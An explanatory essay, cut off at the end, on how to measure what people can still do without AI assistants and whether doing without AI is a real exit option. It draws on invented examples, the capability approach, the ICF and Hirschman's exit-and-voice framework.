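# Measuring what people can still do without AI, and whether it counts as a real exit option

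## What is being measured, and why

Unassisted performance is how well a person does a task without the AI tool or other aid they normally use. Researchers and schools were measuring it long before chatbots existed. Aviation psychologists have tested whether pilots who rely on automation can still fly by hand, other researchers have studied how fast people lose skills they stop practising, and schools give supervised exams that students take without their notes.

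With general-purpose AI, such measurements can also help show whether people could stop using it. A person who relies on an AI system is freer to leave it if they can still get the work done another way. Such an alternative is an exit option if taking it up would not be too great a burden. Switching to a rival AI service is a provider exit, and doing without AI altogether is a full exit. Unassisted performance matters mainly for a full exit, since a rival service would write a competent letter even for someone who cannot write one.

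### Four numbers for one task

Suppose an electricity company has billed Ruth for a meter reading that cannot be right, and she has thirty days to contest the bill in writing. For two years an AI assistant has written letters like this for her. A tester gives her two practice bills of equal difficulty and asks for a letter about each, one with the assistant and one without. A marker who does not know which is which scores both out of 100, looking at whether the letter identifies the disputed charge, backs the complaint with evidence and asks for a definite remedy. (Ruth, her neighbours below and all their figures are invented.)

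Ruth scores 88 with the assistant, which is her assisted performance, and 52 without it, which is her current unassisted performance. The second exercise is a withdrawal test, in which people who have been using an aid do the task after losing it.

The third number is the adequacy threshold, the lowest unaided score at which Ruth could do the task well enough for her purposes. It does not come from testing her. She wants the bill corrected and does not care about elegant prose, so if letters scoring 60 usually get such bills corrected, her threshold is 60. The fourth is the time to regain proficiency, which is how much practice she would need after two years of disuse to return to a stated standard. Suppose she would need six hours to return to a score of 60.

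The 36-point difference between the two scores is a poor measure of Ruth's dependence on the assistant, because it grows whenever the assistant improves. If next year's model raises her assisted score to 96, the difference widens to 44, even though she can write just as good a letter on her own as before. The assisted score is still useful for showing what she would give up by leaving, but whether she could manage at all depends on the 8 points between 52 and 60.

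That shortfall doesn't necessarily leave Ruth dependent on the aid. Fallback capability is the level a person could reach without the aid, given a stated time to prepare or relearn. Ruth can probably find six hours in thirty days, so her fallback capability over that period reaches the threshold. It would not if the letter were due tomorrow morning. A figure for fallback capability therefore can't be interpreted without the time allowed.

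Ruth may have scored 52 with the best letter she could write, or she may have given up after ten minutes because the work had become tedious. A low score from someone who stopped early is weak evidence about what they can do, so persistence, the willingness to keep trying a task unaided, needs its own measurement.

### Skill loss and skill never formed

Ruth used to write these letters herself. Her neighbour Tom, who is nineteen, has never written a formal letter without an assistant. Another neighbour, Amira, uses the assistant as often as they do but has stayed in practice at work.

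| Invented figures | Assisted now | Unassisted two years ago | Unassisted now | Threshold | Practice needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 88 | 71 | 52 | 60 | 6 hours |
| Tom | 88 | 50 | 52 | 60 | 40 hours |
| Amira | 90 | 68 | 66 | 60 | none |

Ruth's case is skill loss, the decline of an ability she once had. Tom's is skill never formed, because he used the aid for the work he would have learned from. They have the same two scores and the same threshold today, but Ruth needs a refresher, while Tom needs to be taught. Strictly speaking, his forty hours are therefore the time he needs to acquire the skill, not to regain it.

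They also differ in what a study could detect. Ruth's score fell 19 points from her own earlier score, while Tom's rose slightly, so a before-and-after study would show no harm to Tom. To find out what he missed, a researcher has to compare him with similar people who learned to write letters without the assistant.

### Why usage data cannot settle it

The company that runs the assistant would have trouble telling the three neighbours apart, because they all make the same request about as often and all get a good letter.

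*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) provides notation for this problem. *Y* is the immediate output, such as the finished letter. *K*₀ and *K*₁ are a person's unassisted capability before and after a period of use, and the change in capability is Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀. Researchers must measure capability with the tool removed, and it includes retention over time and transfer to unfamiliar problems. On the single letter she wrote, Ruth's *Y* scores 88 points and her Δ*K* is 52 − 71 = −19, though a proper estimate of *K* would also need a delayed test and a different sort of dispute.

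Usage data contain *Y* but neither *K*. The largest source that Fan discusses is the Anthropic Economic Index, which the AI company Anthropic built from more than four million conversations with its assistant. It classes roughly 57% of them as augmentation, in which the person and the assistant work on something together, and 43% as automation. The larger share is weak evidence that people are keeping their skills, because the labels describe a style of interaction, and Fan treats them as at best a noisy guide to who did the thinking. Someone can follow a long series of hints passively, or check a ready-made answer line by line. "Write a letter disputing this bill" is the same request whether it comes from Amira, who would notice a mistake in the letter, or from Tom, who would not. None of the data sources in the review records the knowledge a user brings.

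The data also skew towards people whose skills have already formed. Fan matched the Index to the education requirements of 670 US occupations and found average AI exposure of 12–13% in those that need a bachelor's degree or more, compared with less than 1% in those that need little preparation. This pattern across occupations does not identify which individual users are still learning, since a professional learning an unfamiliar programming library is a novice at that task.

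Fan argues that existing measurement cannot determine whether AI is eroding skills across the population, but does not claim that this is happening. Such measurement is possible in principle. Tutoring platforms log each step of a student's work and set their own tests, so they routinely connect what students do with what they learn. General-purpose assistants have no such tests built in. Fan's review is narrative and takes much of its usage data from a single company, but this part of the argument hardly depends on the data, because a log of work done with AI contains no unaided attempts, however large it is.

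### An official record of ability with and without aids

Health statisticians faced a similar problem decades ago. In May 2001, all 191 member states of the World Health Organization endorsed its *International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health (ICF)* as the international standard for describing and measuring health and disability. It covers activities from walking to managing a household and allows two ratings for each, capacity and performance. *The ICF* (2024), an overview on the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes capacity as what an individual can do in a standardised environment, often a clinical assessment, and performance as what the person actually does in their usual surroundings. Both ratings use a scale from 0 (no problem) to 4 (complete problem).

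For a man who lost a leg and walks with a cane, the performance rating describes how he gets around his own neighbourhood with the cane, including on steep pavements. The capacity rating describes how he would walk without the cane on a flat, dry floor. The classification also has optional ratings for performance without assistance and capacity with assistance.

Unassisted performance, as defined above, is a test score, so it is closer to what the ICF calls "capacity." The ICF always uses "performance" to mean what people do in ordinary life.

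The four combinations matter for test design because moving from performance to capacity changes both the surroundings and the aid. If Ruth had written her 88-point letter at her kitchen table and her 52-point letter in an examination hall, some of the 36-point difference would be due to the hall. To measure the assistant's effect alone, a tester has to keep the setting the same and remove only the assistant, as the optional ratings allow.

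The ICF's way of reading the gap between capacity and performance does not carry over so easily. *The ICF* treats the gap as a guide to what could change in a person's environment to improve their performance. A cane that lets a man reach the shops is a success, and no clinician would take it away to make him more independent. An AI assistant may be such an aid for a user with severe dyslexia. A low unaided score is then no reason to prescribe practice, and the exit option worth securing is probably access to another aid. The measure has to allow for such users so that it does not count good support as a failing.

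The classification produces a profile of functioning rather than a yes-or-no verdict on whether someone is disabled. Users set the threshold to suit their purpose, an approach worth copying. But the classification covers only health, so nobody could use it in its current form to code Ruth's letter.

### From a choice on paper to an effective one

The numbers so far describe Ruth, but whether she is free to leave also depends on the electricity company. Development economists call a choice effective if the person can carry it through to its result. Alsop and Heinsohn (2005) build a framework for measuring this in *Measuring Empowerment in Practice*, a World Bank working paper that presents their own views. They ask whether the opportunity to choose exists, whether the person uses it, and whether the choice brings the result the person wanted. One of their examples is a woman in Benin who wants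 to send her daughter to school. An analyst would find out whether there is a school within reach, whether the mother decides to send the girl, and whether the girl then attends. The mother faced no legal bar, but her husband thought the schooling a poor investment, and the school's staff discouraged her.

Ruth has the opportunity if the company accepts a letter she has written herself. She uses it if she writes one, and she achieves her aim if the company corrects the bill. Use is an awkward measure of exit, because an exit can be real even if nobody takes it. Like Tom, Amira never writes her own letters, so a count of people who do would put the two of them in the same group, although she could leave the assistant tomorrow. The measure should capture the result Amira would get if she tried, which we can find out only by testing her or waiting for her to leave.

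Alsop and Heinsohn attribute a person's success or failure to two groups of causes, agency and opportunity structure. Agency is the ability to envisage options and choose among them, which they measure by the person's assets, including skills and literacy. Opportunity structure is the set of laws, rules and customs under which the person acts. In their example, both affected an Indian farmer who had sensibly decided to get a bank loan for an irrigation system. The bank required him to complete twenty forms, put up all his land as collateral and have a lawyer confirm his title, and he could not read. He got the loan once the procedural obstacles were removed and illiteracy no longer held him back.

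The farmer's case suggests that the adequacy threshold depends partly on the institution. Ruth needs 60 points partly because of how the company handles disputes. If it printed a one-page dispute form on the back of every bill, the threshold might drop to 45, and she could leave the assistant without any practice. A shortfall can therefore come from the institution as much as from the person, but if only test scores are recorded, it will always look like the person's failing. In Alsop and Heinsohn's scheme, skills are an intermediate indicator. They help explain whether a choice succeeds, but direct evidence has to come from the choice itself.

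### Why the question arose for AI

People have long relied on tools they could not do without, and few thought this dependence needed public measurement. The case for treating AI differently rests partly on an argument about whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott or choose what to buy. It gives at least as much weight to the fact that these systems have needed human labour and thought to run. A state that lives on taxes from its citizens' work, for example, has a reason to give them a say. If AI systems come to do the work more competitively, that reason weakens, and so does the leverage of strikers and consumers. This can happen through firms and governments following their incentives, without any AI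 seizing power, and losing influence in one area makes it harder to resist losing it in the next. The paper warns that the result could be a permanent loss of human influence and possibly extinction.

A population of Toms might come about through what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. Once people expect machines to take over a task, they and their employers have less reason to invest in learning it, which makes the takeover more likely.

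*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges gradual scenarios of this type and identifies uninterrupted technical progress as an assumption they share. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that heavy delegation could end in disempowerment, but argue that delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, institutions that can revise the arrangement, and options for replacing the system. This makes exit more worth measuring, because their point depends on whether the replacement options are real.

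Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements of whole systems, such as AI's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. They do not propose measuring an individual's ability to leave, but their own examples support adding it. A boycott has force only if the customers can do without the product. People who could not contest a bill without their assistant are poorly placed to refuse its maker's next price rise or change of terms, unless a rival service will accept them. High unaided scores would not refute the paper's argument, because a population that writes well without AI might still lose its influence if employers and governments stopped needing its work. The measure is also useful without that argument, since Ruth has her own reasons for wanting to know whether she could leave.

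Anyone designing such a measure has to decide first whether unaided ability is part of effective choice at all, then which exit a person really has and which tasks to test. They then need to consider methods, starting with withdrawal tests, evidence from ordinary work, and lessons about standards, causes, decline and relearning from research on manual flying, satellite navigation and disused skills. Next are supervised examinations and how to get from individual scores to a population figure. They can judge how much the evidence supports only after these steps.

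## Deciding whether unaided ability is part of effective choice

Ruth can get her electricity bill corrected today because the assistant will write the letter for her. Whether she also needs to be able to write it herself depends on what an effective choice consists of, so a test score can't settle it. The most developed answers come from the capability approach, which the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced in 1980 and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and others have extended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* explains that, in this approach, people's freedom depends on what they are able to do and be, and so on the kind of life they are effectively able to lead.

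### Capability sets

Functionings are the things a person does or is, such as being well fed, having a home or following public affairs, and a capability is the ability to achieve one. In *External Capabilities*, Foster and Handy (2008) describe how work and income give people command over goods and services, which they convert into capabilities before choosing which functionings to achieve. The conversion varies from person to person. An income that keeps one woman nourished may not buy enough food for another who is pregnant, and the weather or a foreign country's trade policy can change what either can afford. Such influences are called conversion factors. They apply to AI too, since a subscription to an assistant is more useful to someone who reads easily than to someone who struggles with the replies.

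A person's capability set contains all the combinations of functionings open to them. Take two functionings, getting a wrong bill corrected and writing one's own letter, and mark each 1 if the person achieves it and 0 if not. Leaving luck aside, Amira and Ruth have these sets today:

- Amira: (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0)
- Ruth: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0)

Amira can get her bill corrected with her own letter or with the assistant's. Ruth needs the assistant's, because her own letter would fall below the threshold. If the assistant suddenly became unavailable, both women would lose (1, 0). Amira would still have (1, 1), while Ruth could only send a letter that fails or send nothing.

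How much worse off Ruth is than Amira depends on what matters. If only getting the bill corrected matters, they are equally well off as long as the assistant works. If writing one's own letter is valuable in itself, Amira is better off even while it works. If what matters is how well each could withstand losing the assistant, Amira is better off because of the options she would still have. The philosophers discussed below disagree largely about which of these comparisons to make.

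Amira never uses her ability to write letters, so whether losing it matters depends on whether unused options have any value. In standard consumer theory they have none, as Sen (1987) points out in *Freedom of Choice*. The value of a set of affordable goods is the value of the best item in it, so a shopper who lost every option except the one she was about to choose would be no worse off. By that reasoning, Amira would be no worse off without her ability, provided the assistant kept working. Sen replies that how much freedom people have is a separate question from how much good it does them. Amira would have fewer options whether or not the loss harmed her interests. He also distinguishes the value of freedom as a means to other things from its value as an end, and much of the dispute about unaided ability depends on which of these people mean.

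*Unpacking functionings and capabilities, part 1* (Robeyns, 2014) presents Nussbaum's distinction between internal capabilities, external circumstances and combined capabilities. An internal capability is an ability the person has developed, such as being able to argue a case. A combined capability is that ability together with circumstances that allow the person to use it. An eloquent critic who lives under censorship has the internal capability but not the combined one.

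A combined capability includes an internal one, but whether Ruth must be able to write the letter herself depends on how we describe the functioning. If it is writing a persuasive letter, the internal part is writing skill. If it is getting a bill corrected, the internal part may only be noticing that the bill is wrong, telling the assistant so and checking what comes back. Nussbaum's distinction is a good reason to record Ruth's abilities separately from her circumstances, but it doesn't determine which abilities to test.

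### Getting a result without producing it

Sen (2009), in *The Idea of Justice*, separates direct control from effective power. People have direct control when they bring about a result themselves, and effective power when the result follows from what they want, whoever does the work. Someone who acts through a lawyer or a loyal friend has effective power, and so does an unconscious patient whose doctor chooses the treatment the patient would have chosen. The basic capability approach therefore concerns what a person can achieve, whether or not they achieve it alone.

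The political philosopher G. A. Cohen disagreed and accused Sen of "athleticism", the view that people living a good life must achieve everything by their own active choice and effort. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, defends Sen by arguing that what counts is whether a person's preference decides the outcome, even if the person never makes a choice. He quotes Sen's example of police officers who keep the streets safe because citizens want them safe, and who thereby serve the liberty of a citizen who plays no part in policing.

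Getting a result through an assistant seems to count as effective power only if people get the result because they want it. In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen contrasts this with good luck, as when a believer happens to practise the religion that the state enforces anyway. He also contrasts it with benevolence. A doctor who knows that a patient refuses medicines derived from cruel animal experiments gives effect to the patient's wishes by respecting that refusal, whereas prescribing such a medicine because it would work better serves the patient's welfare.

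Suppose Ruth and Tom each want the electricity company to remove a charge, but the assistant drafts a polite letter asking to pay it by instalments. If Ruth notices and has the draft changed, the letter she sends is an exercise of her power. If Tom sends the draft without noticing, he has not got what he wanted, and if it had asked for the right thing, he would only have been lucky. Pettit accepts that people can control an arrangement without directing it from day to day, as long as they would step in and change it once it stopped serving their preferences. They can do that only if they are able to tell when it no longer serves them.

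Indirect control therefore requires some unaided ability, though much less than writing the letter does. Ruth must know what she wants and notice when a draft does not ask for it. A tester could check this by giving her two finished letters, one requesting the wrong remedy, and asking which she would send. Sen adds in a footnote that freedom requires an adequate opportunity to reason about what one really wants. This requirement matters more for an AI adviser than for most tools, because people may ask it what they should want as well as how to get it.

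### Options that depend on someone's favour

Pettit also gives the most direct argument for caring whether Ruth could manage without the assistant. He imagines an oil-rich ruler who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his income on his poor subjects. They get plentiful food, excellent teachers, subsidised helicopter travel around the country and, if seriously ill, flights to the best hospitals abroad. They may refuse any of it. They live well and will probably continue to, but Pettit thinks they lack the capability to live well, because they depend on one man who is free to stop paying.

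Pettit argues by analogy with a familiar point about preferences. A prisoner does not become free by learning to like prison, so freedom cannot just mean getting the option one prefers. Similarly, if options that last only while a powerful person is well disposed were enough for freedom, people could make themselves free by learning to flatter that person or hide from him. Pettit finds this absurd and concludes that freedom requires options that do not depend on another person's favour. He connects this with the republican tradition in political thought, which holds that a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if that power goes unused.

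An AI company resembles the ruler in some respects, since it can raise the price, withdraw a model or close an account. Unlike the ruler, it is bound by contracts and faces competition, and Pettit accepts that independence from favour comes in degrees. But under his argument, it is not enough to reply that the company will probably behave well, because the same is true of the ruler.

If Ruth could write her own letters, she would not depend on the company's favour for them. Other things might also free her from that dependence. Pettit describes three ways in which ordinary people control a government without doing much themselves: it may fear their reaction, it may face campaigners who represent them, or rules may make those in charge suffer when the public suffers. Each has a counterpart in the market for AI, such as customers who would leave, consumer groups, and laws that require notice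 before a service ends. The argument therefore supports independence from arbitrary power, and unaided ability is only one way to get it. Unaided ability matters most where the other ways are weak. In particular, a threat to leave has little effect if the customers could neither do the work themselves nor find another supplier.

Sen thinks options that depend on other people's favour can still count towards freedom. In *The Idea of Justice* he imagines a disabled woman who cannot leave her house without help. If nobody helps her, she stays indoors. She can go out whenever she likes if a social security scheme or a group of volunteers always sends helpers, or if she employs well-paid servants who have to obey her. A republican would call her unfree when she relies on volunteers, since their goodwill could run out. Sen agrees that servants give her a kind of freedom that volunteers do not.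 But he thinks it would be a mistake to treat the woman with volunteers as no freer than the woman stuck indoors, because the difference between them is enormous and a supportive society would then do nothing for her freedom. He wants to keep both capability and independence as separate aspects of freedom.

A measurer can follow him by recording separately whether Ruth can get the bill corrected and what that depends on. A single score that was lowered because she used an assistant would group her with people who have neither an assistant nor the skill.

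Qizilbash, in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, narrows the gap between the two views. If the disabled woman's self-respect requires that she not depend on volunteers, she can achieve it with employees but not with volunteers. Self-respect is itself a valuable functioning, so the capability approach can distinguish the two situations without drawing on republicanism. He also discusses Nora, the wife in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband mostly lets her do as she pleases but could restrict her at any time. When she leaves him, she says she must try to educate herself. Qizilbash reads her decision partly as a wish to expand her own capabilities, and not only to escape his power. But his argument works only for people who feel as Nora does. Some users would be ashamed to need help with a letter and others would not care, so a tester who wants to count self-respect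 has to ask them.

Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit give a different reason why fallback options matter. In *Disadvantage* (2007) they argue that people need their functionings to be secure as well as achievable now. A casual worker who can pay this month's rent but has no idea about next month's is worse off than a tenant with the same income and a permanent job. The insecurity is a disadvantage even if the worker always manages to pay, because the worker lives with the worry and may give up other things to guard against the risk. Ruth's access to her assistant is insecure in a similar way, since a bankruptcy or a long outage could cut it off without anyone exercising power over her.

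Security in this sense can also come from outside the person. A second assistant from an unconnected company might protect Ruth as well as her own skill would. She needs something to fall back on, and her unassisted performance is evidence about only one possible fallback, her own skill.

### Abilities held through other people and things

However, people do much of what they can do through others. Foster and Handy use the term "external capabilities" for abilities that a person has through a direct relationship with somebody else. In one of their examples, a farmer with an internet connection looks up crop prices in nearby markets and tells the friend next door, who can then sell at a better price despite having no connection and perhaps not knowing how to use one. They also draw on the economists Basu and Foster, who observed that illiterate people benefit from living with someone who can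 read. If a new clinic hands out leaflets about its services, a woman who can't read them can still learn what they say from her daughter, but a test of the woman's own reading would not measure this ability.

If a friend's knowledge can enlarge a farmer's capabilities, perhaps an assistant's output can enlarge Ruth's. This extension is an analogy, because Foster and Handy define external capabilities by relationships between people, and a subscription is closer to a purchase than to a friendship. Their caveats also fit assistants well. They accept that external capabilities can be inferior to a person's own, that quality depends on who provides them, and that the provider may refuse to share. They suggest that skills such as literacy may pass easily from one person to another, while higher-order capabilities such as reasoning may not. If so, an assistant is a better substitute for a person's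 own ability when it writes a letter than when it judges whether the letter is worth sending.

A single test also cannot show whether, over time, borrowed ability helps people build their own or takes away their reason to learn. It may help, as when a mother keeps her children healthy and teaches them hygiene in the process. But the farmer's friend may never bother to get a connection, just as Tom never bothered to learn to write a letter. Foster and Handy leave open which effect is stronger and suggest that it depends on the situation.

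Andy Clark and David Chalmers go further in *The Extended Mind* (1998), arguing that a tool can be part of a person's mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while another visitor, Inga, recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked. On this view, a test that takes away his notebook does not show what Otto himself can do, because it removes part of his mind.

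Clark and Chalmers set four conditions, which Otto's notebook meets: it is constantly with him, he can consult it easily, he trusts it automatically, and he put the information there because he had accepted it earlier. Ruth's assistant may meet the conditions about availability and trust, but it fails the one about earlier acceptance because it writes sentences she has never seen. Their account would not disqualify the assistant just because it could disappear. They argue that brains fail too, in sleep or drunkenness, so a resource only has to be generally there when needed.

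Even if the assistant did qualify, Ruth would still have reason to worry. Otto owns his notebook, whereas Ruth's provider could change her assistant overnight. Clark and Chalmers remark that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Their argument therefore strengthens Ruth's claim that the provider should not remove or alter the assistant without warning, but it does not protect her if the provider does.

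### Independence as a poor ideal

Disability theorists object to valuing what people can do unaided. Michael Oliver, a British sociologist who helped to found disability studies, argued that professionals tend to judge independence by whether people can do tasks such as washing and dressing without help, whereas disabled people define it as control over their own lives. By the second standard, someone who gets dressed in fifteen minutes with an assistant's help and goes to work may be more independent than someone who takes all morning to dress alone. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay adds that dependence is a normal part of human life. Everyone relies on others' care in infancy, most people do again in illness or old age, and even adults who seem self-sufficient depend on a great deal of work by other people. A measure that gives the highest scores to people who need no help treats this normal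 condition as a defect and scores disabled people lowest.

The objection is right about scores of that kind. Sen similarly writes in *The Idea of Justice* that complete independence of others' help "sometimes may not even be the most important thing to achieve". The ICF allows for this by rating capacity and performance separately.

But control over one's own life includes control over the help. A man whose personal assistant can be reassigned without notice has reason to complain, even if he has no wish to dress himself. *A Life of One's Own* (De Wispelaere and Casassas) argues that the republican view suits the concerns of the disability rights movement partly because it identifies the power that both individuals and the state can hold over disabled citizens. Applied to AI, the objection is a reason not to treat unaided ability as an ideal of how people should live, but we still need to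 ask what a user could do if a company withdrew the help.

### Four aids compared

These arguments lead to three questions about any aid: who could take it away (from Pettit's ruler), how likely that is (from Wolff and de-Shalit's concern with security), and whether using it weakens the underlying ability (from Foster and Handy's worry about learning). The answers below are rough judgements for an ordinary adult user, and nobody has measured the four aids on a common scale.

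| Aid | Who can withdraw it | How likely that is | Whether use weakens the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectacles | Nobody from a distance, though they can break | Low, and a spare pair covers most of the risk | No |
| Calculator | An examiner or employer who bans it | Low outside examinations | Possibly, if it replaces practice in arithmetic |
| Satellite navigator | The maker of the app, or whoever runs or jams the signal | Short failures happen, long ones are rare in peacetime | Plausibly, for finding one's way |
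| AI adviser | The company, by changing the price, the terms or the model | Changes are common, complete loss less so | Plausibly, most of all where it does the thinking |

A very low unaided score can be harmless. A short-sighted driver might be helpless without glasses, but practice would not improve her eyesight, and selling her the glasses gives no one power over her, because if her optician refused to serve her again, she would go to another. We would learn nothing about her freedom by testing her without them.

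People who use a calculator need a different ability from the one it replaces. Few adults need long division, but they do need enough number sense to notice that a restaurant bill for two cannot come to £4,000. The reason to keep this ability is to catch mistakes, usually one's own in pressing the keys, since people are very unlikely to lose access to calculators.

A satellite navigator can fail mid-journey. A driver who loses the signal at a junction has no time to practise, so only her current ability to find the way without it matters. A wrong turn usually does little harm, and a road sign or a passer-by may help her correct it. Depending on the navigator is much more serious where a wrong turn could be fatal, as on a mountain in winter.

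The AI adviser does worst in the comparison because its risks reinforce one another. As Ruth's own skill declines, her threat to leave becomes weaker, and the company has less reason to keep its terms attractive to her. Wearing spectacles doesn't start this process. The adviser also covers many tasks, including some she would need to leave it, such as comparing rival services or judging whether advice is any good. She may well find another provider, but that is a different exit from managing without AI, and its value should be assessed separately.

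### Three verdicts

The four aids do not all call for the same verdict, and neither do all the tasks that people give to an AI adviser.

One possible verdict is that unaided ability is part of choice itself. A measurer who accepts this tests the ability directly and reports the result, no matter how secure the person's access to the aid is. This makes sense when it matters that people decide for themselves, as in how to vote, whether to accept a risky operation, or what would be a fair settlement of a dispute. It also makes sense for recognising when an assistant hasn't done what one asked. The tester would have to find out whether Ruth can say what she wants and spot a letter that asks for something else, which her 52 for composition doesn't measure. The tester should remove only the advice and leave in place aids that let a person take part, such as a screen reader or a human interpreter.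 Otherwise the test will mark people down for their disabilities.

Alternatively, unaided ability is insurance for choice, and its value depends on the risk it covers, so a measurer has to assess the person and the aid together. This view fits Ruth's letters best, because she doesn't care about letter-writing for its own sake and only wants to avoid being stranded. The measurer should estimate her fallback capability within the notice she would actually get. The thirty days she has to reply are enough for her, but may not be for Tom, who has far more to learn, unless Amira would write his letter for him. The measurer should record backups such as Amira's help, or a second assistant that wouldn't fail along with the first, before calling a low score a problem. Testing should focus on tasks where losing the aid would do serious harm at short notice. A low probability of withdrawal justifies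 less effort to maintain unaided ability, but by Pettit's argument it doesn't remove the company's power, so the measurer should report who holds that power alongside the estimate of risk.

The remaining verdict is that unaided ability is irrelevant once access is secure. Spectacles already meet this condition for most people who can afford them. A measurer who applies it to an AI adviser can examine access instead of testing users. This means finding out on what grounds the provider may cut someone off, how much notice it must give, whether the user can appeal, and whether a replacement would still work after the same failure. A company's good record is not enough, because the oil-rich ruler had one too. If access is secure, there is no reason to test Ruth. If the company later changes its terms, the measurer has to examine access again, and an earlier unaided score would then be useful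 for comparison.

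## Working out which exit a person really has

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked what stops firms and other organisations from getting worse. Dissatisfied customers can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit costs the firm money and may push it to improve. The possibility of exit also gives complaints more force, if the customer has somewhere else to go.

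Hirschman noticed that exit can fail even in a competitive market. If several firms sell products with the same fault, each loses dissatisfied customers but gains the others', so none has much reason to fix the fault. If all AI assistants began to favour their makers' commercial partners when giving advice, Ruth could switch assistants every month without getting better advice. Each switch would be a provider exit, and only a full exit would take her business away from the industry.

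He also observed that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they tend to be the ones who would have complained most effectively. Of the three neighbours, Amira is probably the closest to this kind of customer. If she stops using the assistant, its maker loses someone who would have noticed its mistakes, and Tom is no better off. One person's ability to leave doesn't necessarily protect the people who can't, so researchers have to work out each person's exits separately.

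### Listing the alternatives

The measurer starts with a particular event, such as one company closing Ruth's account or a government banning AI assistants, and specifies how long it lasts and how much notice she gets. The measurer then lists everything Ruth could use instead and crosses out whatever would fail in the same event.

| Alternative | Kind of exit | What could remove it along with the assistant |
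|---|---|---|
| Rival AI service | Provider exit | A supplier that both companies use, a ban on all such services, or a rush of new users |
| Open-weight model on her own computer | Provider exit | A power cut, a broken computer, or a rule against any use of AI |
| Human professional | Full exit, if the professional works without AI | The same outage, if the professional relies on AI too |
| Friend | Full exit, on the same condition | The same outage, or many people asking at once |
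| Her own skill | Full exit | Too little time to practise |

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so people can run it on their own machines. No company can withdraw a copy that Ruth has already downloaded, but she needs a computer powerful enough to run it.

The measurer also rules out alternatives that Ruth couldn't arrange in time, couldn't afford, or couldn't use to reach her adequacy threshold. Measurers can easily forget to ask whether the professional relies on AI. A solicitor who drafts every letter with the same assistant may be unable to help when it fails.

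### What the exit is worth

An exit is worth the quality of the best remaining alternative, less the cost of using it. For an event *e*, let *A*(*e*) be the set of alternatives that survive it, and let *q* and *c* be the quality and cost of each. The value of the exit is then

*V*(*e*) = the largest value of *q* − *c* among the alternatives in *A*(*e*),

or zero if no alternative is better than doing nothing. The two quantities need a common scale. Here quality is the marker's score divided by 100, and the cost is the amount of quality Ruth would give up to avoid the fee, the effort or the wait.

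Suppose Ruth's laptop is too old to run a useful model and Amira is too busy to help. Ruth then has three alternatives (all figures are invented):

| Alternative | Quality | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival service | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Professional | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Own skill, after six hours' practice | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

If only her current provider fails, her exit is worth 0.80 whether or not she can write, so her own skill adds nothing. If all AI services fail, the exit is worth 0.45 with her skill and 0.40 without it, so the skill adds 0.05. If the professionals are fully booked as well, she has only her own skill, which adds the full 0.45.

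Ruth's cost of 0.15 for six hours works out at 0.025 an hour. At the same rate, Tom's forty hours would cost 1.00, which is more than an adequate letter is worth to him. Amira needs no practice and already scores 0.66. If all three have the same access to rivals and professionals, their own skill adds these amounts:

| What fails | Ruth | Tom | Amira |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 0 | 0 | 0 |
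| All AI services | 0.05 | 0 | 0.26 |
| All AI services, with professionals fully booked | 0.45 | 0 | 0.66 |

Ruth's column assumes that she has time for her six hours' practice. Without it, her own skill would add as little as Tom's.

Averaging across events would hide most of this. Suppose that of every hundred interruptions, ninety affect one provider, eight affect all AI services, and two affect all AI services while professionals are fully booked. Ruth's skill then adds 0.013 on average, which looks negligible, but more than two thirds of that comes from the two interruptions when professionals are fully booked. Anyone measuring this should therefore report the value for each event separately from the probabilities, which are usually much harder to estimate.

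The same calculation applies when a service gets worse without failing. Ruth's assistant scores 0.88 and, ignoring what she already pays for it, its maker can let that score fall by 0.08 before she would do better with the rival. If the whole industry declined together, she would accept a loss of 0.43 before writing her own letters. Her weak writing therefore gives the industry as a whole much more power over her than it gives any one company.

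The rule is crude in some ways. It counts only the best alternative, although two independent ones are safer than one, and it ignores combinations, such as a letter that Ruth drafts and a friend corrects. Income also matters, because some people can't afford a solicitor's fee that others would find only a nuisance.

### Failures that reach several providers

Services from competing companies may depend on the same supplier. On 18 November 2025, a faulty configuration file disrupted Cloudflare, a company that handles internet traffic for many websites. For several hours, many people could not reach ChatGPT or Claude. Paying for both as a precaution would not have helped them, but an open-weight model on a home computer would have kept working.

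On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity all went down within hours of one another. The news site TechCrunch suggested that people leaving ChatGPT might have overloaded the other two, but nobody confirmed this. If that is what happened, a rival can fail even when it shares no equipment with the first service, because too many people turn to it as their backup. Professionals can also get fully booked when too many people rely on them as a backup.

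A customer often can't see these connections. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) gives the example of a British financial firm that uses one outside model for its customer-service assistant, several internal tools and the analysis of new clients' documents. No single use may be critical, but the firm would lose them all at once if the model became unavailable. Shelby therefore recommends assessing the provider as well as each use. For Ruth, that would mean finding out whether her solicitor and the electricity company's helpline use the same model that writes her letters.

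### What people did when access stopped

Outage records show when a service failed and came back, but usually not whether its users opened a rival, did the work themselves or waited. Researchers have looked more closely at what happened in Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban late that month.

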